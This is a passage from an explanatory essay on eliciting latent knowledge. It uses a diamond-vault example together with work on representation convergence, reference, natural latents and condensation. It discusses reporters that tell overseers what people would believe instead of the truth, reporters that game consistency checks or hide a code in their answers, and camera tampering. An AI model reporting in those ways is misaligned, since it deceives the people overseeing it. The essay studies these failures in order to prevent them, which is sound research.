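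Newer evidence supports the other side. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) connects vision models to a language model trained only on text, using a single rotation fitted on about 30,000 captioned pictures. The combination can produce captions such as "A surfer riding a wave on a surfboard." *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the internal directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word or label. One rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately matches these directions between vision and language models, and it also works for words it was not fitted on.

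These results fit together fairly well if networks share broad categories, such as surfers and waves, but organise the details differently. Chance can't explain that similarity, but it's much less than a common model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores of this kind can't determine what a representation stands for. For example, two networks could match perfectly even though each has a state that responds in the same way to diamonds and to pictures of diamonds.

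### The shortest model and the trained one

A rough count of bits suggests that, in the taxi experiment, a simplicity prior should strongly favour the true street map over an incoherent one. Each street takes about 24 bits to name its two ends, 3 for its direction and perhaps 16 for its length, so all 9,846 streets take about 420,000 bits. A standard program for finding shortest paths adds little. The smallest taxi model has 89.3 million parameters, which take about 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits each, more than 3,000 times as many as the map and program. This figure is only an upper limit on the length of what the model learned, but the real map also produces no errors.

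Training didn't find it, perhaps partly because training doesn't penalise a network's size (Section 5). Another reason may be that short programs can be slow. A route-finding program may check thousands of streets before it chooses a turn, while a transformer performs a fixed amount of calculation per turn, so it may have to store many partial answers. The bias towards simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured therefore depends on what a particular kind of network can easily compute, and is not a preference for the shortest program. Liu and colleagues changed the result by changing the inputs and how far back the network could look.

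Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations, even in networks whose outputs are correct. In a fractured representation, information that belongs together is split into redundant pieces, as if a network had a separate law of gravity for each planet. In an entangled one, things that should be independent affect each other, so correcting the law for Mars might also change the predicted orbit of Venus. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that tests on ordinary data largely miss these faults, because two representations can give the same outputs on that data but respond differently when someone intervenes. If the hypothesis is right, larger networks could keep getting better at prediction without their representations becoming less fractured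 or entangled.

In the taxi and orbit experiments, the researchers had written the short true model and could expose a bad one with a detour or a question about forces. The experiments therefore test whether training reaches a model that is both simple and true. They can't show whether the simplest model is true when a false one makes all the same predictions, as in the vault while the screen is intact. They also complicate the search for what a predictor has learned, because a trained network may represent the diamond's position with several partial internal variables, used for different kinds of footage, instead of a single one.

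## What makes an internal variable stand for one thing in the world and not another?

Suppose a researcher does find a single variable inside the vault's predictor that switches on whenever the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal. The variable might stand for the diamond or only for the picture. Once a thief has put up the screen, the variable is false if it stands for the diamond but still true if it stands for the picture, so we can't compare it with the world until we know which one it stands for.

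In the equation from Section 1, the map $\varphi$ from the world to the answer determines what an internal variable stands for. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg required that map to be simple. Hilary Putnam showed what can happen if we allow any map.

### How to make a false theory true

Putnam was attacking realism, the view that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis restates the argument in roughly these steps.

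1. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name then refers to whoever best fits the detective's theory.
2. Suppose that all our words get their reference in this way, and all at once. The right interpretation is then any assignment of things to words that makes our whole theory true.
3. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, such an assignment exists.
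4. So a consistent theory can't be false, unless it is wrong about how many things there are.

The third step needs little mathematics. A consistent theory is true of some possible arrangement of objects. We can pair those objects with things in the real world and let each word apply to the things paired with its original objects. The theory is then true of those things, because any set of pairs, however arbitrary, counts as a relation here.

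Take a theory of the vault on which there are exactly three things, the diamond, the pedestal and the camera. The diamond is on the pedestal, the camera films the diamond, and no other pair stands in either relation. Here are three ways to interpret it:

| Word | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading | Reading after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | diamond | pedestal | screen |
| "pedestal" | pedestal | camera | pedestal |
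| "camera" | camera | diamond | camera |
| "is on" | (diamond, pedestal) | (pedestal, camera) | (screen, pedestal) |
| "films" | (camera, diamond) | (diamond, pedestal) | (camera, screen) |

The first two readings are for a vault with its diamond in place. On the permuted reading, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true because the pair (pedestal, camera) belongs to the set we assigned to "is on". We moved every name and every pair in the same way, so no sentence of the theory changes its truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) describes Putnam's own version, in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, but "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world.

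The last column is more worrying. The thief has taken the diamond, so the three things in the room are a screen, the pedestal and the camera, and the theory is false on its ordinary reading. But every sentence is true if "diamond" refers to the screen and "is on" refers to the pair (screen, pedestal). There are six ways to assign the three names to the three things, and for each, some choice of pairs makes the theory true. The theory could be false on every reading only if the room contained a different number of things.

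The mathematician Max Newman had made nearly the same point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains Newman's theorem that any collection of things has relations with any given structure, provided it contains the right number of things. Saying that some such relations exist therefore tells us only how many things there are. Lutz (2017) points out in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that Russell's view can be read another way. We would know a great deal if we knew the structure of the particular relations that hold between objects, and the only thing we didn't know was which objects they are.

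Newman's point is another reason to keep probes simple. If a network has enough distinct internal states, a complex probe could map them to any description of the vault.

### Natural referents

Lewis thought Putnam's conclusion was incredible, and took the argument to show that something besides the truth of our theory must constrain what words refer to. He favoured a constraint that G. H. Merrill had suggested in 1980, under which collections of things are more eligible as referents if their boundaries follow real similarities in nature. Only a few collections meet this condition. Most are miscellaneous, like one of Lewis's examples, the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

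For Lewis, eligibility comes in degrees. The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other things are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to define them from these properties. The chains are long for cats and pencils, and far longer for completely miscellaneous classes. Lewis holds that the right interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents with the truth of the theory.

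This is much like a two-part code (Section 1), with the length of the definitions replacing the length of the hypothesis. But here the theory is already fixed, and simplicity selects an interpretation of it. A simple theory can therefore be false on its simplest interpretation, which is the result a realist wants.

To see how the balance might work in the vault, suppose the predictor's variable has switched on 1,000 times, once when the diamond was gone and the camera was filming a screen. These numbers are invented.

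| What the variable stands for | Definition | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | 20 bits | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| The diamond is on the pedestal, or a screen shows it there | 35 bits | 0 bits | 35 bits |
| The picture shows a diamond on a pedestal | 25 bits | 0 bits | 25 bits |

The 10 bits record which of the 1,000 cases was the exception. As Lewis wanted, his constraint makes the "or" interpretation lose to the first, even though the "or" interpretation makes the variable right every time. But pictures are not miscellaneous objects, and here the picture wins. If the record had contained no theft, the diamond would have won by 5 bits, and the variable would have been false at the next theft. So naturalness excludes bizarre referents much more firmly than it decides between a thing and its image. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. He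 thought, for example, that undetached parts of rabbits were only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all.

These lengths depend on the vocabulary we start from, as description lengths did in Section 4. Lewis answers that the world determines which vocabulary is right, and that physics discovers it. Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky".

### Just more theory, or a cause?

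Putnam objected that any such constraint is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "words refer to natural things" to our theory, we can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" like any other words, and some assignment will make the enlarged theory true.

Lewis replied that Putnam's rejoinder confuses obeying a constraint with making a description of it true. A driver can't obey a speed limit by redefining "kilometre". Michael Resnik's objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the rejoinder requires a theory to be able to express every condition we might place on its interpretation. But a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can't define its own truth, so it can't express even the condition that all its sentences are true. Most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Resnik, though Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended the rejoinder at length.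 Lewis's reply seems right, but it shows only that some constraint could fix reference, not which one does.

Many philosophers would say that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, in the right sort of way. On this view, what a variable stands for depends on its history. If a predictor learned from footage of real diamonds, its variable stands for diamonds and is false after a theft. If another predictor were identical inside but had learned only from footage of screens, its variable would stand for images on screens, and the same internal state would be true. Lewis describes a similar case, a brain in a vat whose word "Vienna" refers to part of the computer program that feeds it experiences. If reference works like this, a researcher can't determine what a variable means from activations alone.

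The causal view has its own difficulty with the vault. The diamond reflects light into the camera, the camera produces footage, and the footage switches the variable on. The diamond and the footage are both causes, so a causal theorist must still say which one the variable stands for. Lewis preferred to include causal facts among the descriptions that fix reference, because he thought a purely causal theory worked less often than its supporters believed.

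### Conditions for a belief

Researchers who study language models need a working standard before philosophers settle this question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief.

- **Accuracy:** a read-out of the state is right about most statements where we know the answer and expect the model to know it. True beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well.
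- **Coherence:** the read-out gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, gives paraphrases the same verdict, and also works for combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same read-out works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to decide what to write. If researchers change the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry", for instance, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

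We can apply these conditions to probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained in 2023 for accuracy alone. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that these statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. So the probes met the accuracy condition on the original statements but failed the coherence condition. Their accuracy also can't show whether the model used what they detected.

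In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested more directly whether a model uses a truth direction. They changed the model's activations along a candidate direction and measured how its "true" and "false" verdicts changed. But the best direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi more recently found that truth directions vary with the task and the prompt (Section 5), so uniformity still seems to be a weak point.

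Even a state that met all four conditions could represent something that merely coincides with truth on every statement researchers can check. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners. ARC's problem of distinguishing what is true from what people would believe is similar. The use condition may help if the tests go beyond the footage. If the vault's variable stands for the diamond, switching it off should change the system's predictions about both the next frame and what a visitor would find on the pedestal.

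### When two models must share a variable

Another approach is to ask when a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another, such as a person's own model of the vault. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two ideal learners, Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the footage from two cameras, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must satisfy mediation, which means that the observations are independent once we know the latent, as the witnesses' accusations were once we knew whether Smith was guilty (Section 2). It is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because any moderately large chunk of the gas reveals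 it, and distant chunks are roughly independent once we know it.

The theorem states that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must contain all the information the two observations share. Each observation alone determines Alice's latent, so Bob's must determine it too. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation trivially, so Alice's latent must be computable from either observation alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

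The result also holds approximately. The entropy $H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$ is the average number of bits someone who knows Bob's latent would still need to learn Alice's. If his latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and hers misses redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Suppose, for example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bound then implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

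In a vault with two cameras that a thief can fool together, "the picture shows a diamond" is a natural latent. Either camera reveals it, and the remaining variation is independent noise in each image. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is not exactly natural, because a picture from either camera could be staged. Suppose half of all vaults are visibly empty, and one in a million of the pictures showing a diamond is staged. "The diamond is on the pedestal" then misses each condition for a natural latent by only about 0.00001 bits, and any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it to within about 0.00002 bits. But this bound is an average over all vaults, so Bob's model could be wrong about every staged picture and still meet it.

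If a search for good-looking videos raised the staged share to one in five, the redundancy error would be 0.36 bits. The bound would be 0.72 of the 0.97 bits there are to know about the diamond. So the theorem's guarantee is strong when thefts are rare but very weak when the system is likely to cause them.

The conditions can also fail in other ways. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from each observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of observations have no such quantity. Alice and Bob must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe. A trained network may have no latent that satisfies mediation, especially if its internal picture is as inconsistent as the taxi model's map of Manhattan. Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between trained networks as a sign that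 concepts converge in practice, but the evidence in Section 6 was mixed.

### Condensation

Most world models contain many latent variables, some relevant to everything and others to a single detail. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers this case. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares it to organising the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better.

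*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses the topic, animals or tools, and then three words are drawn at random from that topic's two words, "cat" and "dog" or "hammer" and "saw". The topic carries one bit, and each word adds one more. We can store this information in several ways:

| Notebooks | Total stored | Cost of asking about word 1 | Cost of asking about words 1 and 2 |
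|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| One complete notebook per word | 6 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| A shared topic notebook and one short notebook per word | 4 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The first and third methods store the same total amount, so a preference for short descriptions favours neither, even though only the third answers every question with the least possible work. Demski similarly points out that the shortest program that produces some data could be an incomprehensible mess rather than the beautiful scientific theory people may imagine.

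In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents, and each has a scope, the set of observations it helps to determine. The information needed to answer a question about some set of observations is everything in the latents whose scope overlaps that set, excluding what latents of wider scope already supply. A condensation is perfect if this amount equals the minimum for every possible set of observations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that this is possible only if each latent can be worked out from any single observation in its scope. The latents must also depend on one another only through those of wider scope, and together they must determine the observations. The word example meets these conditions, since "cat" alone reveals the topic.

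Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations agree: for any scope, the latents in one model whose scopes equal or contain it together determine the corresponding set of latents in the other, and vice versa. Another of his theorems limits how far two imperfect condensations can differ. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

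One observation rarely reveals everything relevant to it. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore proposes looser conditions, under which a latent need only be recoverable from enough of the observations in its scope. He still finds them too strict for many cases. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the whole tree and another a single branch. If recovering the tree's outline requires some pixels from the branch, the two latents are hard to separate unless the tree is much larger than the branch. In a random walk, two good models can divide the path at different points, so that a variable in one corresponds to a few variables in the other rather than just one. Eisenstat says the theory needs examples that are less artificial.

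Demski adds that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, although the results depend on it.

*Elementary condensation* applied the score to small language models. On artificial data with known shared features, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On a task where the shared information was which of 50 words had come first, principal component analysis, an older statistical method, scored better. These results compare ways of extracting features from a network. The post also suggests a test of Eisenstat's agreement theorem, which is to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether they find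 the same concepts with the same scopes. This experiment had not yet been run.

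## Is honest reporting simpler for a model than saying what people would believe?

Even if the vault's predictor contains a variable for the diamond, somebody still has to read it. One way is to train another program to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. That program could learn to report what the predictor represents or to say what a person would believe.

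### Two ways to pass the same training

Christiano and colleagues call this second program the reporter. For simplicity, they suppose that both the predictor and people reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend directly on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

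A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's picture of the world into the person's. To say where the diamond is, it searches the points in space for the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the footage, the plan and the predicted video. If a thief carries the diamond past the camera, both answer that it is gone. If a perfect screen hides the theft, the translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is on its pedestal.

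As Section 1 noted, people can label only cases they understand, and in those cases both reporters are right. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator has an advantage because it reproduces their mistakes. Suppose the translator is 1,000 bits shorter and there are a million labels. Recording each wrong label as an exception adds about 20 bits to the translator, so 50 wrong labels cancel its advantage.

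The learning theorems don't help here, because they all define success in terms of observed data. Kelly's guarantee (Section 3) requires evidence that eventually refutes a wrong answer, but undetectable tampering leaves no evidence against the belief that a reporter is honest. PAC learning guarantees a low error rate on new examples from the same source. Here that source is people's answers, so the guarantee is of agreement with people, which a human simulator achieves perfectly. Solomonoff's bound (Section 4) limits errors in predicting observations, but a false answer about a hidden theft isn't such an error.

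Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. They prove that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns the highest possible reward copies the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between the systems that earn the highest reward may produce one that copies the evaluator instead of an honest one.

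A method that prefers shorter or faster reporters isn't indifferent in this sense, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem shows that feedback on answers isn't enough to choose between the reporters. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system use the same variables. That leaves out translating between the system's model of the world and people's, which could make honesty complicated.

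### Better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a predictor that would make it fail. The breaker's predictor only has to be conceivable, because the goal is a method that works however training shapes the predictor.

The builder starts by improving the labels. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and finds nothing wrong. A simulator of that observer would give wrong answers in training, but the breaker can replace it with a simulator of someone who checks all hundred.

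The builder next gives people AI assistants that help them do science. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to discover something than any process that also explains it, so the predictor could still use facts that nobody has understood. Finally, the builder has people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best. That net might have no variable for a diamond, in which case people could use it to label only the video. Each proposal makes people harder to fool, but a reporter that simulates these better-informed people still does well in training.

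### The length of a dictionary

The builder next proposes a simplicity prior. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while a direct translator seems to need only a mapping between the predictor's variables and people's, which should be shorter.

The breaker points out that the dictionary's length depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents solid objects, as people do, the dictionary can be short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and even longer if it represents atoms or fields. The simulator's length depends only on people, so if the predictor is strange enough, the simulator is shorter than the dictionary.

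Christiano and colleagues make this more precise using Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells from Section 4. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. They imagine people in this world who can't see individual cells, only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people have worked out that there are several kinds of object. A "D", for example, has size 5 and moves diagonally, and regions of disorder emit a D in 2% of steps. The predictor tracks every cell.

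The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. If a pattern fills a square $n$ cells wide, this can take $n^2$ bits. The simulator has to store how each kind behaves, and larger objects don't necessarily behave in more complicated ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five kinds of object. The simulator needs 60 bits for each kind's behaviour and $2\log_2 n$ bits for its size, plus a single set of 1,000 bits for people's method of reasoning.

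| Width of each object | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 45 bits | 1,316 bits |
| 16 cells | 1,280 bits | 1,340 bits |
| 17 cells | 1,445 bits | 1,341 bits |
| 100 cells | 50,000 bits | 1,366 bits |

The translator is far shorter when objects are small, as real gliders and blinkers are, and far longer when they are large.

This comparison may overstate the translator's complexity, because a large pattern can have a short description. If an object often emerges from disorder, the translator could identify it as, say, the fourth most common moving pattern that the rules produce. This description takes few bits, but finding the pattern takes a very long search. Christiano and colleagues consider something similar for a predictor that represents quarks. A reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search for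 an arrangement of quarks that fits them, rather than storing the arrangement itself. The stored facts would have to rule out things that only make people think there is a diamond, or the search would find the human simulator again.

### Charging for time and for late results

Perhaps training should penalise computation as well as length. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's whole model of the situation, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

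The breaker replies, much as before, that if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, looking something up may involve a great many of them, while the person's model stays the same size. But the builder has a better answer this time. Nobody can reason perfectly about a complicated scene, so a simulator can always improve its answers by computing more, whereas the translator can use the reasoning the predictor has already done. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough for the extra reasoning to matter and the predictor can still answer them. An encrypted message, for instance, would be hard for the simulator, but the predictor might not be able to decode it either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether suitable questions exist, but find this approach more hopeful than anything earlier in the game.

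"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, the last of which is the predicted video. A translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen later rips.

Sometimes, though, what people will believe is settled before the facts are. Suppose a skilled thief alters the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond. Once the camera is altered, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, even after the theft. A reporter could therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut gives the right answers in training but the wrong one for this thief.

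A translator works only with its own predictor. It might find the diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, a check that would be meaningless in another predictor. A simulator needs only the video and the plan, so it works with almost any predictor. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The reasoning is that a dictionary between two languages contains a lot of information about both, so the bits used to describe a translator should reduce the bits needed to describe the predictor.

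But the saving can't exceed the length of the predictor. The rule of the Game of Life takes at most 768 bits (Section 4), so saving all of them would make little difference to a translator of 50,000 bits. A real predictor also needs a description of how the world starts out, which could be very long, and Christiano and colleagues don't consider the question settled. A simulator can also be made to work with only one predictor, like the translator, if it spot-checks the predictor and answers nonsense when it isn't the expected one.

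In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose ways to train honest reporters. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's state varies, even if the video stays the same. A reporter that simulates what people would believe can satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Other proposals rewarded reporters whose answers help a second AI system with some task. A reporter can earn this reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

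One of the more appealing ideas was to require continuity by penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of attempted thefts the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt takes about two milliseconds and falls between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about attempts nine and ten, while the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". But the penalty requires a measure of how similar two states of the predictor are. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the picture, so the translator would have to change its answer abruptly too.

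None of these counterexamples shows that a penalty would fail with the predictors people actually build. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. This would work if at least one reporter were honest and the others didn't raise too many false alarms.

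### Passing a test of consistency

A simulator handles each case separately, so its answers may form suspicious patterns across cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault's plans normally have a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of altering the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Some plans also have a harmless-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in the computer's memory. The predictor represents that X can corrupt nearby memory and take over the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% for plans with X. People notice X but still put the chance at 1%.

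With X, the predicted video shows a safe diamond about 50% of the time, whereas people would expect 2%. A person watching one of these videos would think that either the vault stopped the thief or something altered the camera, and the two would seem equally likely. The simulator reproduces this reasoning, so it reports each about 25% of the time and hardly ever both at once, because either is enough to explain the video.

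| Answers given X | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

(Christiano and colleagues' figure of 0.5% for both events occurring together in the simulator's case is the share among safe-looking videos only.) The simulator's answers make tampering and safety look mutually exclusive, with no apparent reason why they should be. People can find this pattern without knowing how X works, and training can penalise it.

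A reporter could learn to pass the test by starting from the simulator's answers, looking for features like X, and changing some of its stories until the correlation disappears. For instance, it could report both events in 6% of cases and still report a safe diamond in 25%, when the true figure is 1%. To do this, it has to find out which way people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times would reveal that but might take more computation than honest translation.

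The breaker suggests using a model of intermediate size. If the person's model has $N$ variables, the intermediate one has $2N$ and the predictor has $10^{12}N$, then a thousand runs of the intermediate model involve only 2,000$N$ variables, two billionths of the predictor's size. The cheating reporter might look more consistent than an honest one, because people's beliefs contain errors that a translator wouldn't reproduce.

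Checking that a model's answers are consistent across cases makes cheating harder. Christiano and colleagues compare this to questioning several provers who can't communicate. Each prover's answers must fit the others', though none knows what the others were asked, and finding a false story that works for every combination of questions can take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues think some check may well give honesty a large advantage, but they haven't found one.

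### Can honesty pay for itself?

So far the simulator has carried its own model of people, but it could instead use the one that a predictor of human affairs already contains. Paul Christiano worked on this version of the problem earlier in 2021. He supposed that the predictor takes a trillion bits, that a translator takes 10,000 more, and that a simulator takes only 1,000 more, because it just has to point to the predictor's model of people. A simplicity prior then favours the simulator by 9,000 bits.

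His idea was to recover the cost of the translator from the predictor. People mostly use words correctly, so a reporter that contains the meanings of words also contains much of the information needed to model people. Training would first settle half of the predictor, along with both reporters, at a cost of $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. It would then fill in the other half, including the model of people, on condition that the two reporters agree on the training questions. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible models of people meets that condition, imposing it saves 10,000 bits. The total is

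$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for the simulator alone. Honesty pays for itself but makes no profit, so Christiano needed something else to tip the balance. He suggested adding questions that people get wrong at first but can answer correctly with more care and help.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked with Christiano on attacks on this proposal and described them in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He thought an ordinary simplicity prior might already do as well, since a predictor that models people must contain a lot of information about language that a translator could reuse. But that information may be very hard to extract if the predictor models people as neurons. If it models how people talk, including their mistakes, a translator that copies it will make the same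 mistakes.

The attacks work because a model can impose any condition on its missing half, and this adds only the length of the condition to the model's description. For example, requiring that half to predict the rest of each training input from a part of it might determine most of the predictor, including its grasp of language. Specifying what words mean would then shorten the description no further. Hubinger tried requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead, except for questions that people couldn't be expected to understand. But a model of people with "rocks for brains", who understand nothing, meets that condition on every input because every question is exempt. The condition therefore excludes much less than it seemed to, and he considered this problem basically fatal to the approach.

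Hubinger and Kate Woolverton later proposed what they called the circuit distillation prior. It measures size by the number of gates in a circuit built from simple logical operations. A circuit of this kind can't reuse a gate in a loop, so a long computation needs a large circuit, and the prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones. If $c(f)$ is the size of reporter $f$ and $M$ is the predictor, they give the reporter a total cost of

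$$c^*(f) = c(f) + c(M \mid f),$$

where $c(M \mid f)$ is the size of what we would still have to specify to pick out $M$ from all the predictors with which $f$ answers the training questions correctly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor has a million gates, 200,000 of which model people. The simulator has 100,000 gates and works with any predictor that contains the same model of people, so the predictor's other 800,000 gates remain to be specified, for a total of 900,000. The translator has 800,000 gates and works only with this predictor, so no more gates need to be specified and its total is 800,000. The translator therefore has the lower total, even though it is 700,000 gates larger than the simulator. If it had more than 900,000 gates, the simulator would have the lower total.

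Cheating helps less here than it did against ARC's penalty. If the simulator checks one of the predictor's gates, the check adds a gate to the simulator and removes one from what remains. If it checks only that the predictor has a million gates, an astronomical number of predictors still pass. Short rules are also less of a problem, because they can still require large circuits. For example, a circuit that runs a million Game of Life cells for 100 steps needs at least 100 million gates.

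Hubinger and Woolverton also thought that adding consistency checks would help less than ARC hoped. A reporter could simulate people's answers to the questions they can answer, and answer everything else from a consistent world model of its own. Penalties on size and time would favour the simplest or fastest consistent world over the true one. In the vault, that might be a world in which cameras are always accurate and diamonds stay where people last saw them. Such a world would pass every check for contradictions, though inventing it takes extra gates, which gives the translator some advantage.

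### Facts as the best explanation of what people say

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large share of the optimists he had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to learn honest reporting rather than to game their training. They hope that a system which already has a good picture of the world will find some simple way to put it into words.

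Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues developed a version of this hope in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It should estimate whether a claim is true rather than whether somebody would make it, because a system trained to imitate people would repeat their lies and mistakes.

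Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to separate what is true from what people say. Before training, a program rewrites most texts as records of what somebody said. "The diamond is safe" becomes "the guard said that the diamond is safe". Plain factual sentences are reserved for direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. Whenever the system explains why somebody made a claim, it must consider the hypothesis that the claim is true. A user who wants an honest answer asks about the plain sentence rather than what someone would say.

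They expect reporting the facts to be simpler because one fact can explain many statements. Suppose eighteen of twenty people say the diamond is there. Encoding each report as a coin toss takes 20 bits. If we instead use one bit to record whether the diamond is there, and assume each person is right 90% of the time, the total is about 10 bits. The same fact may also explain what the insurers do and what the footage shows, which would save more bits.

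But the hypothesis that people *believe* the diamond is there explains the twenty reports just as well as the hypothesis that it is there. If everybody watched the same staged video, the belief hypothesis explains them better, because people would have agreed whether or not the diamond was there. A system therefore needs evidence that depends on whether the diamond is there but not on what people believe. Measurements provide some, but a measurement of what the camera recorded is also a measurement of the screen. Bengio and colleagues treat the claim that factual explanations dominate as a premise that needs testing, and have not yet specified a complete method for rewriting the texts.

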